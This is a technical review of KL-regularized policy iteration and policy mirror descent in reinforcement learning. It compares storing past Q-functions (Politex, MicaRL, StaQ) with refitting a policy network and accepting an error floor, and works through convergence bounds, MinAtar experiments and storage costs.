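In state one, the exact sum gives action 1 a probability of 0.91, and the refitted policy gives it 0.79. The probability of action 3 rises from 0.05 to 0.18, although neither estimate favoured it in either state. Allowing a separate constant in each state would not improve the fit, because every row of the sum adds up to zero. The example has no noise, missing data or unfinished optimization.

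Dividing the same sum into more refits changes the final policy here, though it would not in a log-linear class. Suppose the policy already holds $A$, and $B$ arrives in equal parts, with a best rank-one refit after each. The exact policy would end with a probability of 0.91 for action 2 in state two. The refitted policy gives that action a probability of 0.79 with one refit and 0.63 with two. As the number of refits grows, this probability approaches about 0.54, while the probability of action 1 in state one, which the policy learned first, stays at about 0.90.

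The cause is the shape of the policy class near the current policy. Once the logits hold $A$, a small change can rescale the existing pattern $(2,-1,-1)$ in state two but can hardly introduce a different one. That pattern treats actions 2 and 3 alike, so the first small refits discard nearly all the evidence that action 2 is better. The next refits retain slightly more of their parts of $B$ because the stored pattern has begun to change, but the policy has no record of what earlier refits discarded. A larger KL weight splits the path to the same exact policy into more, smaller steps of this kind. The loss remains bounded, consistent with the limit on class error above, but is considerably larger than the loss from projecting the complete sum once.

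A neural policy of fixed size may be unable to represent the sum of past value estimates exactly. The last layer of a typical policy network multiplies a vector of learned state features by a weight vector for each action. If two networks have 512 features each and the features differ, representing the sum of their outputs exactly may take 1,024 features. A network that stays at 512 has to fit the new estimate by changing features that the old estimates also use.

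## The case for storing past value functions

When the action set is small and discrete, an algorithm can store all its past Q-functions instead of training a policy network. It never refits a policy, so $\delta_{k+1}=0$ at every iteration and the averaging theorems apply unchanged. This approach takes memory and computation, and researchers have tried several ways to limit both.

### Politex

*POLITEX* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2019) defines each policy as a softmax of the sum of the Q-estimates for all previous policies. This is KL-regularized policy iteration without an entropy bonus ($\beta=1$). Its regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy over $T$ steps, grows at most as $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}+\epsilon_0T$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\epsilon_0$ is the error that remains in a Q-estimate however much data it uses. The second term is a constant loss per step.

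When the Q-functions are linear in fixed features, storing their sum takes no extra memory. With neural networks, exact Politex must keep every network and evaluate them all to choose each action, so acting gets slower with every iteration. According to Davey and colleagues, Politex in practice saved the last ten Q-functions, and the Politex paper did not study the effect of deleting the older ones.

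Averaging ten estimates doesn't remove much noise. In the earlier two-action example, the average of the last ten estimates ranks the worse action first about 33% of the time, compared with 44% for the latest estimate alone and 0.2% for the average of 400.

A fixed window also keeps the policy from becoming greedy when $\beta=1$. The full sum grows with every iteration, but the window holds only ten estimates, so the policy's temperature stays at $\lambda/10$. With $\lambda=10$, the mean logit gap in the example never exceeds 0.1, a gap at which the policy picks the better action only 52% of the time.

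### A network that grows

*Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Cascading Networks* (Della Vecchia, Shilova et al., 2022) keeps the whole sum in a single network by letting the network grow. Its algorithm, MicaRL, uses a cascade network, an architecture from 1989. At each iteration it freezes the existing hidden neurons and adds $n$ new ones, which take input from the state and all the earlier neurons. Two linear output layers use the hidden neurons as features, one to compute the latest Q-function and the other to compute the sum of all Q-functions so far.

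Because the old neurons never change, the algorithm can update the sum by adding weight matrices. Write $W^Q_i$ for the output weights of the latest Q-function and $W^\Sigma_i$ for those of the sum. Then

$$W^\Sigma_i=\big[\,W^\Sigma_{i-1}\;\;0\,\big]+W^Q_i,$$

where the zeros are the old sum's weights on the new neurons. This is a log-linear policy whose feature set expands at every iteration. Sums of old Q-functions always fit, and new features become available when a new Q-function needs them.

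The new neurons only have to learn the difference between the new Q-function and the previous one. If the policy changes little, that difference should be small and a few neurons should be enough. But adding one neuron at a time often produced dead neurons and poor local optima, so Della Vecchia and colleagues added 10, 20 or 50 per iteration. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of iterations. With 50 neurons per iteration, there are about 12 million connections between hidden neurons after 100 iterations, and there would be 1.2 billion after 1,000.

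The experiments cover four small control tasks, with five random seeds and a million environment steps each. On CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a cart, MicaRL reached the maximum score and stayed there, and the KL divergence between successive policies fell towards zero. The baselines, DQN (a standard value-based method) and A2C (an actor–critic method), kept oscillating. On Acrobot and a discrete version of Pendulum, MicaRL roughly matched DQN. Its Q-function kept a sizeable Bellman error there despite the growing network and plenty of data, so an exact policy update did not solve the evaluation problem. MicaRL learned nothing on MountainCar. It differs from the baselines in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the exact update contributed.

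### Storing the data instead of the networks

In *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration*, Lazić, Yin and colleagues (2021) store data. They first tighten the analysis of Politex by bounding the error of the average Q-function rather than that of each Q-function separately. For Q-functions that are exactly linear in the features, the regret bound then grows as $\sqrt T$ instead of $T^{3/4}$. Over a million steps, the bound is about 1,000 instead of 32,000, ignoring constants. The improvement comes from the same averaging of errors as in the discounted setting.

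Since only the average matters, a single network learns to predict it. A replay buffer holds state–action pairs from all earlier policies, each with the return that followed, and the network fits these returns by least squares. The new policy is a softmax of $k/\lambda$ times the network's output.

This method still has a fitting error, but a later fit can correct an error in an earlier one because Lazić and colleagues fit recorded returns. Refitting a policy copies earlier mistakes because the target includes the previous policy's logits.

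However, the network has to become more accurate as training goes on. Two successive fits imply a policy update that uses the Q-estimate $k\hat Q_k-(k-1)\hat Q_{k-1}$, where $\hat Q_k$ is the fitted average. If each fit has an independent error of 0.01, the implied estimate is off by about 1.4 at $k=100$. The regret bound assumes that the range of this estimate stays bounded, which rules out large jumps between fits.

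Pooling the data also changes the average. In each state, least squares weights a policy's Q-value for an action by how often that policy visited the state and chose the action. Suppose two policies visit a state equally often. The earlier policy chooses an action 50% of the time and has a Q-value of 0 for it, while the later policy chooses it 5% of the time and has a Q-value of 1. The plain average is 0.5, but the least-squares fit gives 0.09. An action that looked bad early can therefore keep a low estimate after it has become good, because later policies rarely try it. Lazić and colleagues call their objective a heuristic.

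They tested it on Cart-pole and on Ball-in-cup, where the agent swings a ball into a cup, with 20 runs per algorithm. The single network performed about as well per iteration as exact Politex and took less time, because choosing an action required only one network. A variant of Politex that averages ten randomly chosen Q-functions was also slower than the single network.

Averaging the networks' weights instead worked best on Ball-in-cup but did not come close enough to the optimum on Cart-pole. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so a network with their average weights may compute a different one. Starting each network from the previous one's weights reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

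If memory is limited, the algorithm can keep a sample of the data. When the buffer held only 1% or 4% of the data, sampling transitions with probability proportional to their squared prediction error worked better than sampling uniformly, especially on Ball-in-cup, where rewards are rare.

These results are evidence that Q-functions need not be stored, at least on two small tasks with one-hidden-layer networks. Storing them has the advantage of not depending on how well a network can fit the average.

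### StaQ's stack of networks

Davey and colleagues return to storing separate networks, but they include an entropy bonus, so old estimates fade and deleting them eventually makes little difference. Their algorithm, StaQ, appears in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* for 2026. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The agent acts with the current policy and adds the transitions to a replay buffer.
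2. It trains a Q-network on the buffer to evaluate the current policy.
3. It pushes a frozen copy of that network onto a stack and, if the stack now holds more than $M$ copies, deletes the oldest.

The policy is a softmax of a weighted sum over the stack:

$$\xi_{k+1}=\frac{1}{1-\beta^M}\,\alpha\big(q_k+\beta q_{k-1}+\dots+\beta^{M-1}q_{k-M+1}\big).$$

The policy update involves no gradient steps. The factor $1/(1-\beta^M)$ makes up for the missing tail of the sum. Without it, the weights in $\tau\xi_{k+1}$ add up to $1-\beta^M$ instead of 1, so the logits would be too small even if every stored network were exactly $Q^\star_\tau$. With $\beta=0.99$ and $M=100$, they would be 63% of the correct size, and the policy would act as if the entropy weight were 1.6 times larger than intended.

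Written as a recursion, the update becomes

$$\xi_{k+1}=\beta\xi_k+\alpha q_k+\alpha w\,(q_k-q_{k-M}),\qquad w=\frac{\beta^M}{1-\beta^M}.$$

The last term replaces $\delta_{k+1}$. It is the error from using a finite stack, and it differs from a refitting error in two useful ways. It is proportional to $\alpha$, so in units of value it lacks the factor $\lambda+\tau$. It also depends on the difference between the newest estimate and the one the algorithm deletes. If the policy converges and the evaluation is exact, the two estimates become equal and the error disappears.

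A larger KL weight still has a drawback, because it brings $\beta$ closer to 1 and so leaves more weight outside the stack. At $M=300$, the factor $w$ is about 0.05 for $\beta=0.99$ and 2.9 for $\beta=0.999$.

### How many networks the theorem requires

The argument that the deletion error disappears assumes that the policy converges, and a large deletion error could prevent that. Theorem 5.1 of the StaQ paper gives a stack size at which it cannot. Write $D_k=\|Q^\star_\tau-\tau\xi_k\|_\infty$ as before. Without evaluation errors, the proof bounds $D_{k+1}$ by a weighted sum of earlier distances, going back $2M$ iterations. The weights add up to at most

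$$\gamma\,\frac{1+\beta^M}{1-\beta^M}+\frac{\beta^M}{1-\beta^M}\cdot\frac{4\gamma(1+\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If this total is below 1, the distance shrinks to zero. The first term is the usual contraction by $\gamma$, slightly weakened. The second comes from the deleted networks and has a large factor, about 79,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. Converting distances between logits into distances between Q-functions contributes one $1/(1-\gamma)$ to this factor, and tracking the error through the policy improvement step contributes another.

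Requiring the total to be below 1 and solving for $M$ gives

$$M>\frac{1}{\log\beta}\,\log\frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma)^2+4\gamma(1+\gamma)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the weight of the missing tail, $\beta^M$, must be below about one part in eight million. This requires $M$ to exceed about 150 for $\beta=0.9$, about 1,580 for $\beta=0.99$ and about 15,900 for $\beta=0.999$, roughly 16 times the averaging window $1/(1-\beta)$.

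When there are evaluation errors, the error floor contains a weighted average of them over the last $M$ iterations, much as in the exact algorithm. It also contains terms from deletion, which shrink exponentially as $M$ grows. The proof has the same gap as the earlier StaQ theorems, and the same repair works once the stack is full, because the corrected weights add up to 1.

Davey and colleagues write that the convergence rate approaches $\gamma$ as $M$ grows. Their equation for the rate implies a limit of $\gamma$ or $\sqrt\beta$, whichever is larger. For $\gamma=\beta=0.99$ the limit is 0.995, so convergence at the guaranteed rate takes about twice as many iterations as they suggest.

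### The MinAtar experiments

Davey and colleagues tested StaQ on the five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, for up to 5 million steps, with 20 seeds per algorithm and game. The policy changes every 5,000 steps, so a run has 1,000 iterations. A stack with $M=1{,}000$ therefore never deletes a network and serves as exact PMD. With $M=1$, StaQ uses only the latest Q-function and has no KL regularization.

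Performance rose almost steadily with $M$ and then levelled off. A single network could be unstable, and its performance sometimes collapsed. A stack of 100 matched exact PMD on most games, and a stack of 300 was nearly indistinguishable from exact PMD on every game.

The theorem's condition requires a much larger stack. The KL and entropy weights in these runs correspond to a $\beta$ of about 0.98 to 0.99 late in training, for which the condition requires roughly 790 to 1,580 networks. But estimates more than 300 iterations old have only 0.2% to 5% of the total weight in the exact sum. The condition covers the worst case, and these games are evidently far from it.

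The other methods in the main comparison share StaQ's evaluation method and differ only in the policy update. One takes natural-gradient steps, as TRPO does. Three train a separate policy network, or actor, following Soft Actor-Critic, ECPO and MDPO. Across the five games, the two actors with a KL penalty scored between StaQ with $M=1$ and StaQ with $M=50$, and the actor without one scored below StaQ with $M=1$.

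StaQ was also faster than the methods with an actor. On Space Invaders, StaQ took 9.6 hours per run with one network and 10.5 with 300, while the three actor–critic methods, which train a second network, took 13.1 to 13.9 hours. DQN took 5.8 hours. The stack adds little time because a GPU can evaluate all the networks in parallel. StaQ also computes the policy's logits for the whole replay buffer just once per iteration, although training uses each stored transition about 26 times.

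A separate comparison reports final scores over 10 seeds. All its baselines except the natural-gradient method also differ from StaQ in how they evaluate policies, explore or store data. M-DQN is a DQN variant that adds a multiple of the policy's log-probability to the reward.

| Task | StaQ, $M=300$ | Natural gradient | TRPO | PPO | DQN | M-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 49 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 21 | 32 |
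| Breakout | 44 | 11 | 15 | 10 | 29 | 41 |
| Freeway | 62 | 61 | 47 | 59 | 55 | 59 |
| Seaquest | 115 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 49 |
| Space Invaders | 229 | 203 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 140 |
| MountainCar | −199 | −200 | −191 | −131 | −105 | −99 |

StaQ has the highest score on every MinAtar game, though its lead over the natural-gradient method is small on Freeway and Space Invaders.

StaQ clearly fails on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. The agent starts with a nearly uniform policy, and Davey and colleagues ran a uniform policy for 5 million steps without reaching the goal. When the agent finds no reward to learn from, the entropy bonus keeps its policy uniform. MicaRL failed on the same task for the same reason. Repeating each chosen action for a random number of steps, ten on average, was enough for StaQ to match the best baseline. An exact update removes the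 refitting error but does not help the agent find rewards.

### What the comparison isolates

The most direct evidence that refitting hurts performance comes from comparing the two methods without a KL penalty. StaQ with $M=1$ and the actor based on Soft Actor-Critic both target the softmax of $q_k/\tau$. StaQ computes this policy directly, while the actor learns it by gradient descent and performs worse. Neither method sums past Q-functions, so the gap in performance comes from the actor's imperfect fit to the softmax of a single Q-function.

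The cause of the gap is less clear for the actors with a KL penalty, because the experiments do not measure $\delta$ or separate its sources. In a small test with three seeds, more gradient steps for the actor improved performance on some games, which suggests that part of the error comes from unfinished optimization. The final runs used 5,000 actor steps per iteration.

The actors also share StaQ's KL weight of 20. A larger KL weight can amplify refitting errors, so an actor with a smaller, separately tuned weight might close some of the gap. The stack also has far more parameters than an actor because it holds 300 frozen copies. Testing a much larger actor would show how much of the advantage comes from the exact sum and how much from the size of the policy.

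Changing $M$ does not isolate the effect of averaging errors either, because a larger stack also makes each policy step smaller. With $\beta=0.99$, the newest estimate makes up all of $\tau\xi_{k+1}$ at $M=1$, 10% at $M=10$ and 1% at $M=300$. Smaller steps can stabilize training even if no errors cancel. Davey and colleagues checked for cancellation separately, on small problems where they could compute the evaluation errors exactly.

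### What storage costs

StaQ needs a finite set of actions because the softmax requires the summed Q-value of every action. For continuous control, Davey and colleagues tried two workarounds on four simulated robots. The first allows only extreme movements along one dimension at a time. The second divides each dimension into seven levels and assumes that the Q-function is a sum of functions, one per dimension, so the policy can choose each dimension independently. The second did better on three of the four robots, but such a sum cannot represent values that depend on combinations of movements, which leaves a persistent evaluation error.

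The MinAtar networks are small, with one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 128 units, and the whole stack of Q-functions fits in 3 gigabytes of GPU memory. For full-sized Atari games, Davey and colleagues expect that memory use and the time to choose an action may become significant. They suggest compressing old Q-functions, which would make the update inexact.

Compression would bring back an approximation error, but a milder one than refitting the policy causes. If the algorithm compresses each Q-function once, the error has the same effect as an evaluation error of the same size, and the KL weight does not amplify it. Repeatedly merging old networks into one would be riskier, because each merge would have to reproduce the previous merged network, including its errors.

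Storing full copies is hardly practical for large language models. One hundred copies of a network with 8 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, take up 1.6 terabytes. The 1,580 copies that the theorem requires at $\gamma=\beta=0.99$ would take up about 25 terabytes, and the policy would have to run all of them for every token it generates.

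## The case for accepting an error floor

A refitted policy network needs only one set of weights, however long training runs. Each refit leaves an error, but theorems about inexact policy mirror descent (PMD) bound the final loss by an error floor plus a term that vanishes with more iterations. If every refit is accurate enough, the floor is low, and it hardly matters whether the errors cancel.

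### A fixed shortfall at every step

Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, whose final version dates from 2023, prove such a bound for policy iteration with an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, and for other convex regularizers. They make two assumptions. The evaluation error is at most $\epsilon_{\max}$ for every state and action, and in every state the new policy's objective falls short of its maximum by at most $\omega$. Because both limits hold everywhere, the bound needs no coefficient for how well the data cover the states. After $k+1$ iterations,

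$$\|Q^\star_\tau-Q^{\pi_{k+1}}_\tau\|_\infty\le\gamma\Big[\big(1-(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)\big)^kC_1+C_2\Big],$$

where $C_1$ depends on the starting point and

$$C_2=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\Big(2+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\lambda+\tau}{\tau}\Big)\epsilon_{\max}+\Big(1+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\lambda+\tau}{\tau}\Big)\omega\right].$$

The factor $(\lambda+\tau)/\tau$ equals $1/(1-\beta)$, the length of the policy's memory. An inexact update can lower the policy's value slightly, and the proof sums these losses over the whole memory.

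The table gives the floor $\gamma C_2$ for $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=0.1$, a perfect Q-function and a shortfall of $\omega=0.005$. The last column gives the approximate logit error corresponding to the shortfall that would lower the floor to 0.1.

| KL weight $\lambda$ | Convergence factor per iteration | Floor at $\omega=0.005$ | Logit error allowed for a floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
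| 0.9 | 0.99 | 8.1 | 0.011 |
| 9.9 | 0.999 | 81 | 0.0011 |
| 99.9 | 0.9999 | 810 | 0.00011 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose much more than 10, so the floors in the last two rows guarantee nothing. At $\lambda=9.9$, the guarantee is useful only if the policy matches its target to within about a thousandth of a logit in every state.

The theorem also assumes exact logit updates, which a refitted network cannot provide. Zhan and colleagues update the logits by the recursion $\xi_{k+1}=\beta\xi_k+\alpha q_k$ and store the result. Their approximate solver produces only the policy that acts, and the next problem starts from the stored logits, so the solver's error at one iteration never enters the sum. Davey and colleagues cite the theorem when they discuss actor–critic methods, but an actor's own logits are its only record of past estimates.

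The substitution from the analysis of refitting error closes this gap. A refitted policy is the exact update for a Q-estimate that is off by a further $(\lambda+\tau)\delta$. One can therefore set $\omega=0$ and replace $\epsilon_{\max}$ with $\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\max}+(\lambda+\tau)d$, where $d$ is the largest refitting error in logits. Zhan and colleagues also have a sharper floor for strongly convex regularizers, which include the entropy bonus. With $\omega=0$ it is

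$$C_3=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(2+\frac{\gamma\,\tilde\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,\tau}\Big)\tilde\epsilon.$$

With a perfect Q-function and refits accurate to 0.01 logits everywhere, $\gamma C_3$ is 0.26 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 9.9 at $\lambda=9.9$. The guarantee still holds after refitting, but at the larger KL weight it is again nearly vacuous.

### Does the bound argue against a KL penalty?

Evaluation errors do the least damage at $\lambda=0$ both in this analysis and in an earlier one by Cen and colleagues. Davey and colleagues say this contradicts the averaging results. The formula for $C_2$ supports their reading, since its evaluation term grows with $\lambda$.

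When the refit is exact, $\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\max}$ and the sharper floor, $C_3$, does not contain $\lambda$. As long as the evaluation error is at most $2\tau$, $C_3$ is no larger than $C_2$ at any KL weight, so the best available floor is the same with or without a penalty. Cen and colleagues' bound contains the factor $2+2\gamma\lambda/\tau$, which grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases. Zhan and colleagues removed that growth with a better proof, so it was not a property of the algorithm.

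Their proof uses the facts that a wrong estimate does harm only by changing the policy and that a KL penalty limits this change. In the worst case, one update lowers the value by at most $\epsilon_{\max}^2/\big((2\lambda+\tau)(1-\gamma)\big)$, but the policy's memory lengthens to $(\lambda+\tau)/\tau$ iterations. Multiplying the two gives a factor of $(\lambda+\tau)/(2\lambda+\tau)$, which falls from 1 to about one half as $\lambda$ grows. Zhan and colleagues round it up to 1 in the published constant. So even in the worst case, where no errors cancel, a KL penalty doesn't make evaluation errors more harmful in this bound. The same isn't true of refitting errors, because $\tilde\epsilon$ still contains $(\lambda+\tau)d$.

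### Average error on sampled states

No dataset covers every state of a large problem, so a bound on the largest error is hard to verify. Analyses of the natural policy gradient use a mean-square error instead. For softmax policies, the natural policy gradient is KL-regularized policy iteration without an entropy bonus.

When the policy is log-linear with features $\phi$, the algorithm chooses weights $w_k$ at each iteration so that $w_k\cdot\phi(s,a)$ approximates $Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ in mean square over sampled states and actions, and then sets $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+w_k/\lambda$. This is compatible function approximation, in which the algorithm regresses the Q-function on the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities. Because the sum of two linear functions of $\phi$ is also linear in $\phi$, the regression only has to fit the new Q-function, not reproduce the old logits.

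Agarwal and colleagues analysed this approach and proved that the natural policy gradient converges at a slower-than-geometric rate with a constant step. Alfano and Rebeschini (2022), in *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization*, obtain a geometric rate (which optimization theorists call linear convergence) by increasing the step size geometrically. Yuan and colleagues later proved a similar result. Alfano and Rebeschini's floor depends on three quantities:

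- the bias error, which remains when the best linear fit cannot express the Q-function;
- the estimation error, which comes from finding that fit with limited data;
- the condition number of the feature covariance matrix, which is large when the data hardly vary along some direction in feature space.

The condition number matters because the optimal policy may visit different states from those in the data. Suppose a feature has a mean square of 0.01 in the data and 1 under the optimal policy. An error of 0.1 in its weight adds only 0.0001 to the mean-square error on the data, but it adds 0.01 under the optimal policy. More data reduce the estimation error but not the bias error.

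### A guarantee for any network

*A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* extends this kind of guarantee to neural policies with an algorithm called Approximate Mirror Policy Optimization (AMPO). AMPO fits a network $f_{k+1}$ to $Q^{\pi_k}+\lambda_k\xi_k$, the Q-function plus the scaled old logits. The new policy is the softmax of $f_{k+1}/\lambda_k$. The KL weight $\lambda_k$ may change between iterations, and AMPO uses no entropy bonus.

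The assumption on the fit limits the root-mean-square size of

$$f_{k+1}-Q^{\pi_k}-\lambda_k\xi_k=\epsilon_k+\lambda_k\delta_{k+1}$$

to some $e$, averaged over a distribution $v_k$ of states and actions. The algorithm's user chooses $v_k$, which may come from a replay buffer.

Two coefficients relate this average to the states that matter. The concentrability coefficient $C$ limits the mean square, under $v_k$, of the ratio between another policy's visits to a state–action pair and $v_k$'s. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, that pair alone contributes $0.001\times100^2=10$. The distribution mismatch coefficient $\nu$ is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy and the current policy visit a state. If the step size $1/\lambda_k$ grows by a factor of at least $\nu/(\nu-1)$ at each iteration, the expected loss after $T$ iterations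 is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(1-\frac1\nu\Big)^T\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_0D_0}{\nu-1}\Big)+\frac{2(1+\nu)\sqrt{C}\,e}{1-\gamma},$$

where $D_0$ is the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the initial one, averaged over the optimal policy's states. With constant steps, the average loss over the run has the same floor, and the other term shrinks as $1/T$.

The theorem holds for any network because AMPO separates the regression from the policy update. Given $f_{k+1}$, the softmax exactly solves a KL-penalized problem in which $f_{k+1}-\lambda_k\xi_k$ replaces the Q-function. The standard inequality for mirror descent applies to that solution, however the algorithm obtained $f_{k+1}$. It does not apply when an algorithm optimizes the penalized objective directly over the network's weights, because the policies a network can express do not generally form a convex set. Vaswani and colleagues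 analysed such a method, and their theorem allows only small steps. With four actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the step-size limit that Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini quote corresponds to a KL weight of about 8 million. Lan had also proved a $1/T$ rate for general function approximation, but assumed that the error is small for every state and action.

However, AMPO's guarantee is numerically weak. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\nu=100$ and $C=1$, the smallest possible value of $C$, the floor is $20{,}200\,e$. If rewards are between 0 and 1, an error of $e=0.01$ gives a floor of 202, although no policy's value can be more than 100 below optimal. A floor of 1 requires $e$ to be about 0.00005.

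Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini also count the samples that AMPO needs when the policy is a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and stochastic gradient descent solves each regression. Up to logarithmic factors, the number grows as $C^2\nu^5/\big((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^4\big)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss. For $C=1$, $\nu=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this gives $10^{11}$ samples before constants. A further factor polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ may apply, and $\varepsilon$ cannot go below a fixed positive floor. The result therefore does not show that a neural network can make $e$ arbitrarily small.

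### Why a limit on size cannot show cancellation

In the two-action example from the first section, averaging removed most of the independent noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.5, but did not remove the constant overvaluation of the worse action by 0.2.

Averaged over both actions, the mean-square error is 0.25 for the noisy estimator and 0.02 for the biased one. The problem has a single state, with $\gamma=0$ and $\nu=1$, and a uniform $v_k$ gives $C=2$. AMPO's floor is then 2.8 for the noisy estimator and 0.8 for the biased one. Neither floor is informative, since no policy can lose more than 0.1. Their order is also wrong, because the noisy estimator has the higher floor even though it leads to the right policy.

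The assumption allows the error to be identical at every iteration, so any floor proved from it has to be high enough for that case. Proving a floor that reflects cancellation requires an additional assumption about how errors at different iterations relate, not just a better proof.

Such an assumption could enter AMPO's proof before the step that bounds the sizes of the error terms. At that point, each iteration has two groups of these terms. One group multiplies the current error by the difference between the optimal policy and $\pi_k$. If the error has mean zero given everything that came before, this product also has mean zero, because neither policy depends on the new error. The other group multiplies the error by $\pi_{k+1}-\pi_k$, and $\pi_{k+1}$ does depend on the error. For small steps, the mean of this second product is of order $e^2/\lambda_k$, so a large KL weight keeps it small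 relative to $e$. The published proof takes absolute values of all these terms, so it doesn't use this difference between the groups.

Sampling noise meets the mean-zero condition, but refitting errors that recur at every iteration do not.

### Fast convergence and averaging

Growing steps lead to a geometric rate for a reason that the error-free case makes clear. Let $\Delta_k$ be the expected loss of $\pi_k$, and let $D_k$ be the KL divergence of the optimal policy from $\pi_k$, averaged over the optimal policy's states. AMPO's proof gives

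$$\nu\Delta_{k+1}\le(\nu-1)\Delta_k+\frac{\lambda_k}{1-\gamma}(D_k-D_{k+1}).$$

If $\lambda_k$ is constant, adding up these inequalities cancels all the divergences except the first and last. The total loss stays bounded, so the average loss falls as $1/T$. If $\lambda_k$ instead shrinks by at least a factor of $1-1/\nu$ at every iteration, then the combined quantity

$$\Delta_k+\frac{\lambda_kD_k}{(1-\gamma)(\nu-1)}$$

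shrinks by that factor too. The KL penalty soon becomes negligible, and the algorithm approaches ordinary policy iteration, which also converges geometrically.

The same schedule changes the weights in the sum. Without an entropy bonus, each Q-estimate enters the logits with weight $1/\lambda_k$. If this weight grows by a factor $r$ per iteration, the newest estimate eventually holds a share $1-1/r$ of the total, and each older estimate's share is divided by $r$ at every iteration. For independent errors, the standard deviation of the weighted average falls only to $\sqrt{(r-1)/(r+1)}$ times that of a single error. The table applies this formula to the noisy estimator.

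| Growth of the step per iteration | Weight on the newest estimate | Probability of ranking the worse action first |
|---|---|---|
| None, after 400 iterations | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| 1.01 (the minimum for $\nu=100$) | 1% | 2% |
| 1.11 (the minimum for $\nu=10$) | 10% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 44% |

Only the constant step keeps improving with more iterations. The others settle at the probabilities shown, and because $\lambda_k$ tends to zero, the policy assigns nearly all its probability to whichever action it ranks first.

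At the minimum growth the theorem requires, the algorithm still averages over about $\nu$ iterations, so growing steps need not put nearly all the weight on the newest estimate. Faster growth doesn't improve the guaranteed rate, which remains $1-1/\nu$ per iteration. But $\nu$ is unknown in practice, so the only way to be sure of satisfying the condition is to grow the step faster than necessary. Doubling the step each iteration satisfies the condition for every $\nu$ of 2 or more, but removes almost all of the averaging.

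Larger batches can make up for the lost averaging of sampling noise. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses several step-size schedules for problems with a fixed number of time steps $H$. Its doubling schedule doubles the batch size along with the step size at each iteration, because a larger step amplifies the sampling error. With a constant or linearly decreasing step size, two simulated transitions per state, action and time step are enough at every iteration, but these schedules need many more iterations. For $H=10$, four actions and an accuracy of 1, the linearly decreasing schedule takes about 333,000 iterations. It loses little averaging, since independent errors end up only about 15% larger than in a plain average of the same number of estimates. But increasing the batch size cannot correct an error caused by the limits of the policy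 class.

A geometric rate may not require growing steps. Khodadadian, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2021), in *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm*, prove that the natural policy gradient also eventually converges geometrically with a constant step. With exact values, the logit gap between the best action and another one eventually grows by a nearly fixed amount per iteration, so the odds of choosing the worse action shrink by a nearly fixed factor. In the two-action example at $\lambda=10$, the gap grows by 0.01 and the odds shrink by 1% per iteration. Convergence is slow, but every estimate keeps its weight.

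The choice of schedule also affects how plausible AMPO's assumption is, and a small $e$ is easiest to justify when the algorithm averages past Q-functions least. With constant steps, the network has to fit the plain sum of all past Q-functions. If their values are around 10, the sum is around 10,000 after 1,000 iterations, but the assumption still limits the error to the same absolute $e$. With fast-growing steps, the latest Q-function outweighs the old sum, so the network only has to fit roughly that function, which is how Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini describe their assumption when the step is large.

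### How small the residual has to be

Even with these objections, there is a good case for refitting. AMPO's floor is proportional to $e$, so a sufficiently accurate refit makes it negligible even if no errors cancel. A large ReLU network can approximate a wide range of functions. If training starts from the old weights, a small policy step leaves little to change, and the user can add gradient steps or neurons if the error is still too large. A very large floor in a worst-case bound also does not mean that the loss is large in practice.

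Experiments give this reply some support. On the control tasks CartPole and Acrobot, AMPO was competitive with PPO, a standard policy gradient method. But these runs used a constant step size of 1, so they did not test the geometric schedule. Good returns on two small tasks also don't measure how accurate the refits were.

The quantity to measure is the refitting error in units of value,

$$(\lambda+\tau)\big(\xi_{k+1}-\beta\xi_k-\alpha q_k\big),$$

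after subtracting its mean over actions in each state. Computing it requires only the old policy, the new policy and the Q-network. The training loss is not a substitute, because the optimizer has already reduced it on the states in the batch. A fair test would use held-out states that the new policy visits, along with states from the best policy available, and would compare the residual with the differences in value between actions. It would also vary $\lambda$, to determine whether the refitting error shrinks with the step.

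In the two-action example at $\lambda=10$, the true difference in value adds 0.01 to the logit gap per iteration. A refit that shifts the gap by 0.01 in the wrong direction each iteration cancels this increase, so a persistent error must be well below 0.01 per iteration to be harmless.

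## The case for aiming at the best policy in the class

If an agent can only use policies from a restricted class $\Pi$, the exact KL-regularized update may be the wrong target. The agent needs the best policy in $\Pi$, and the exact sum of past Q-functions is only one possible route to it. On this view, the update should maximize the penalized objective over the class, averaged over states:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb E_{s\sim\mu_k}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,q_k(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s);\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

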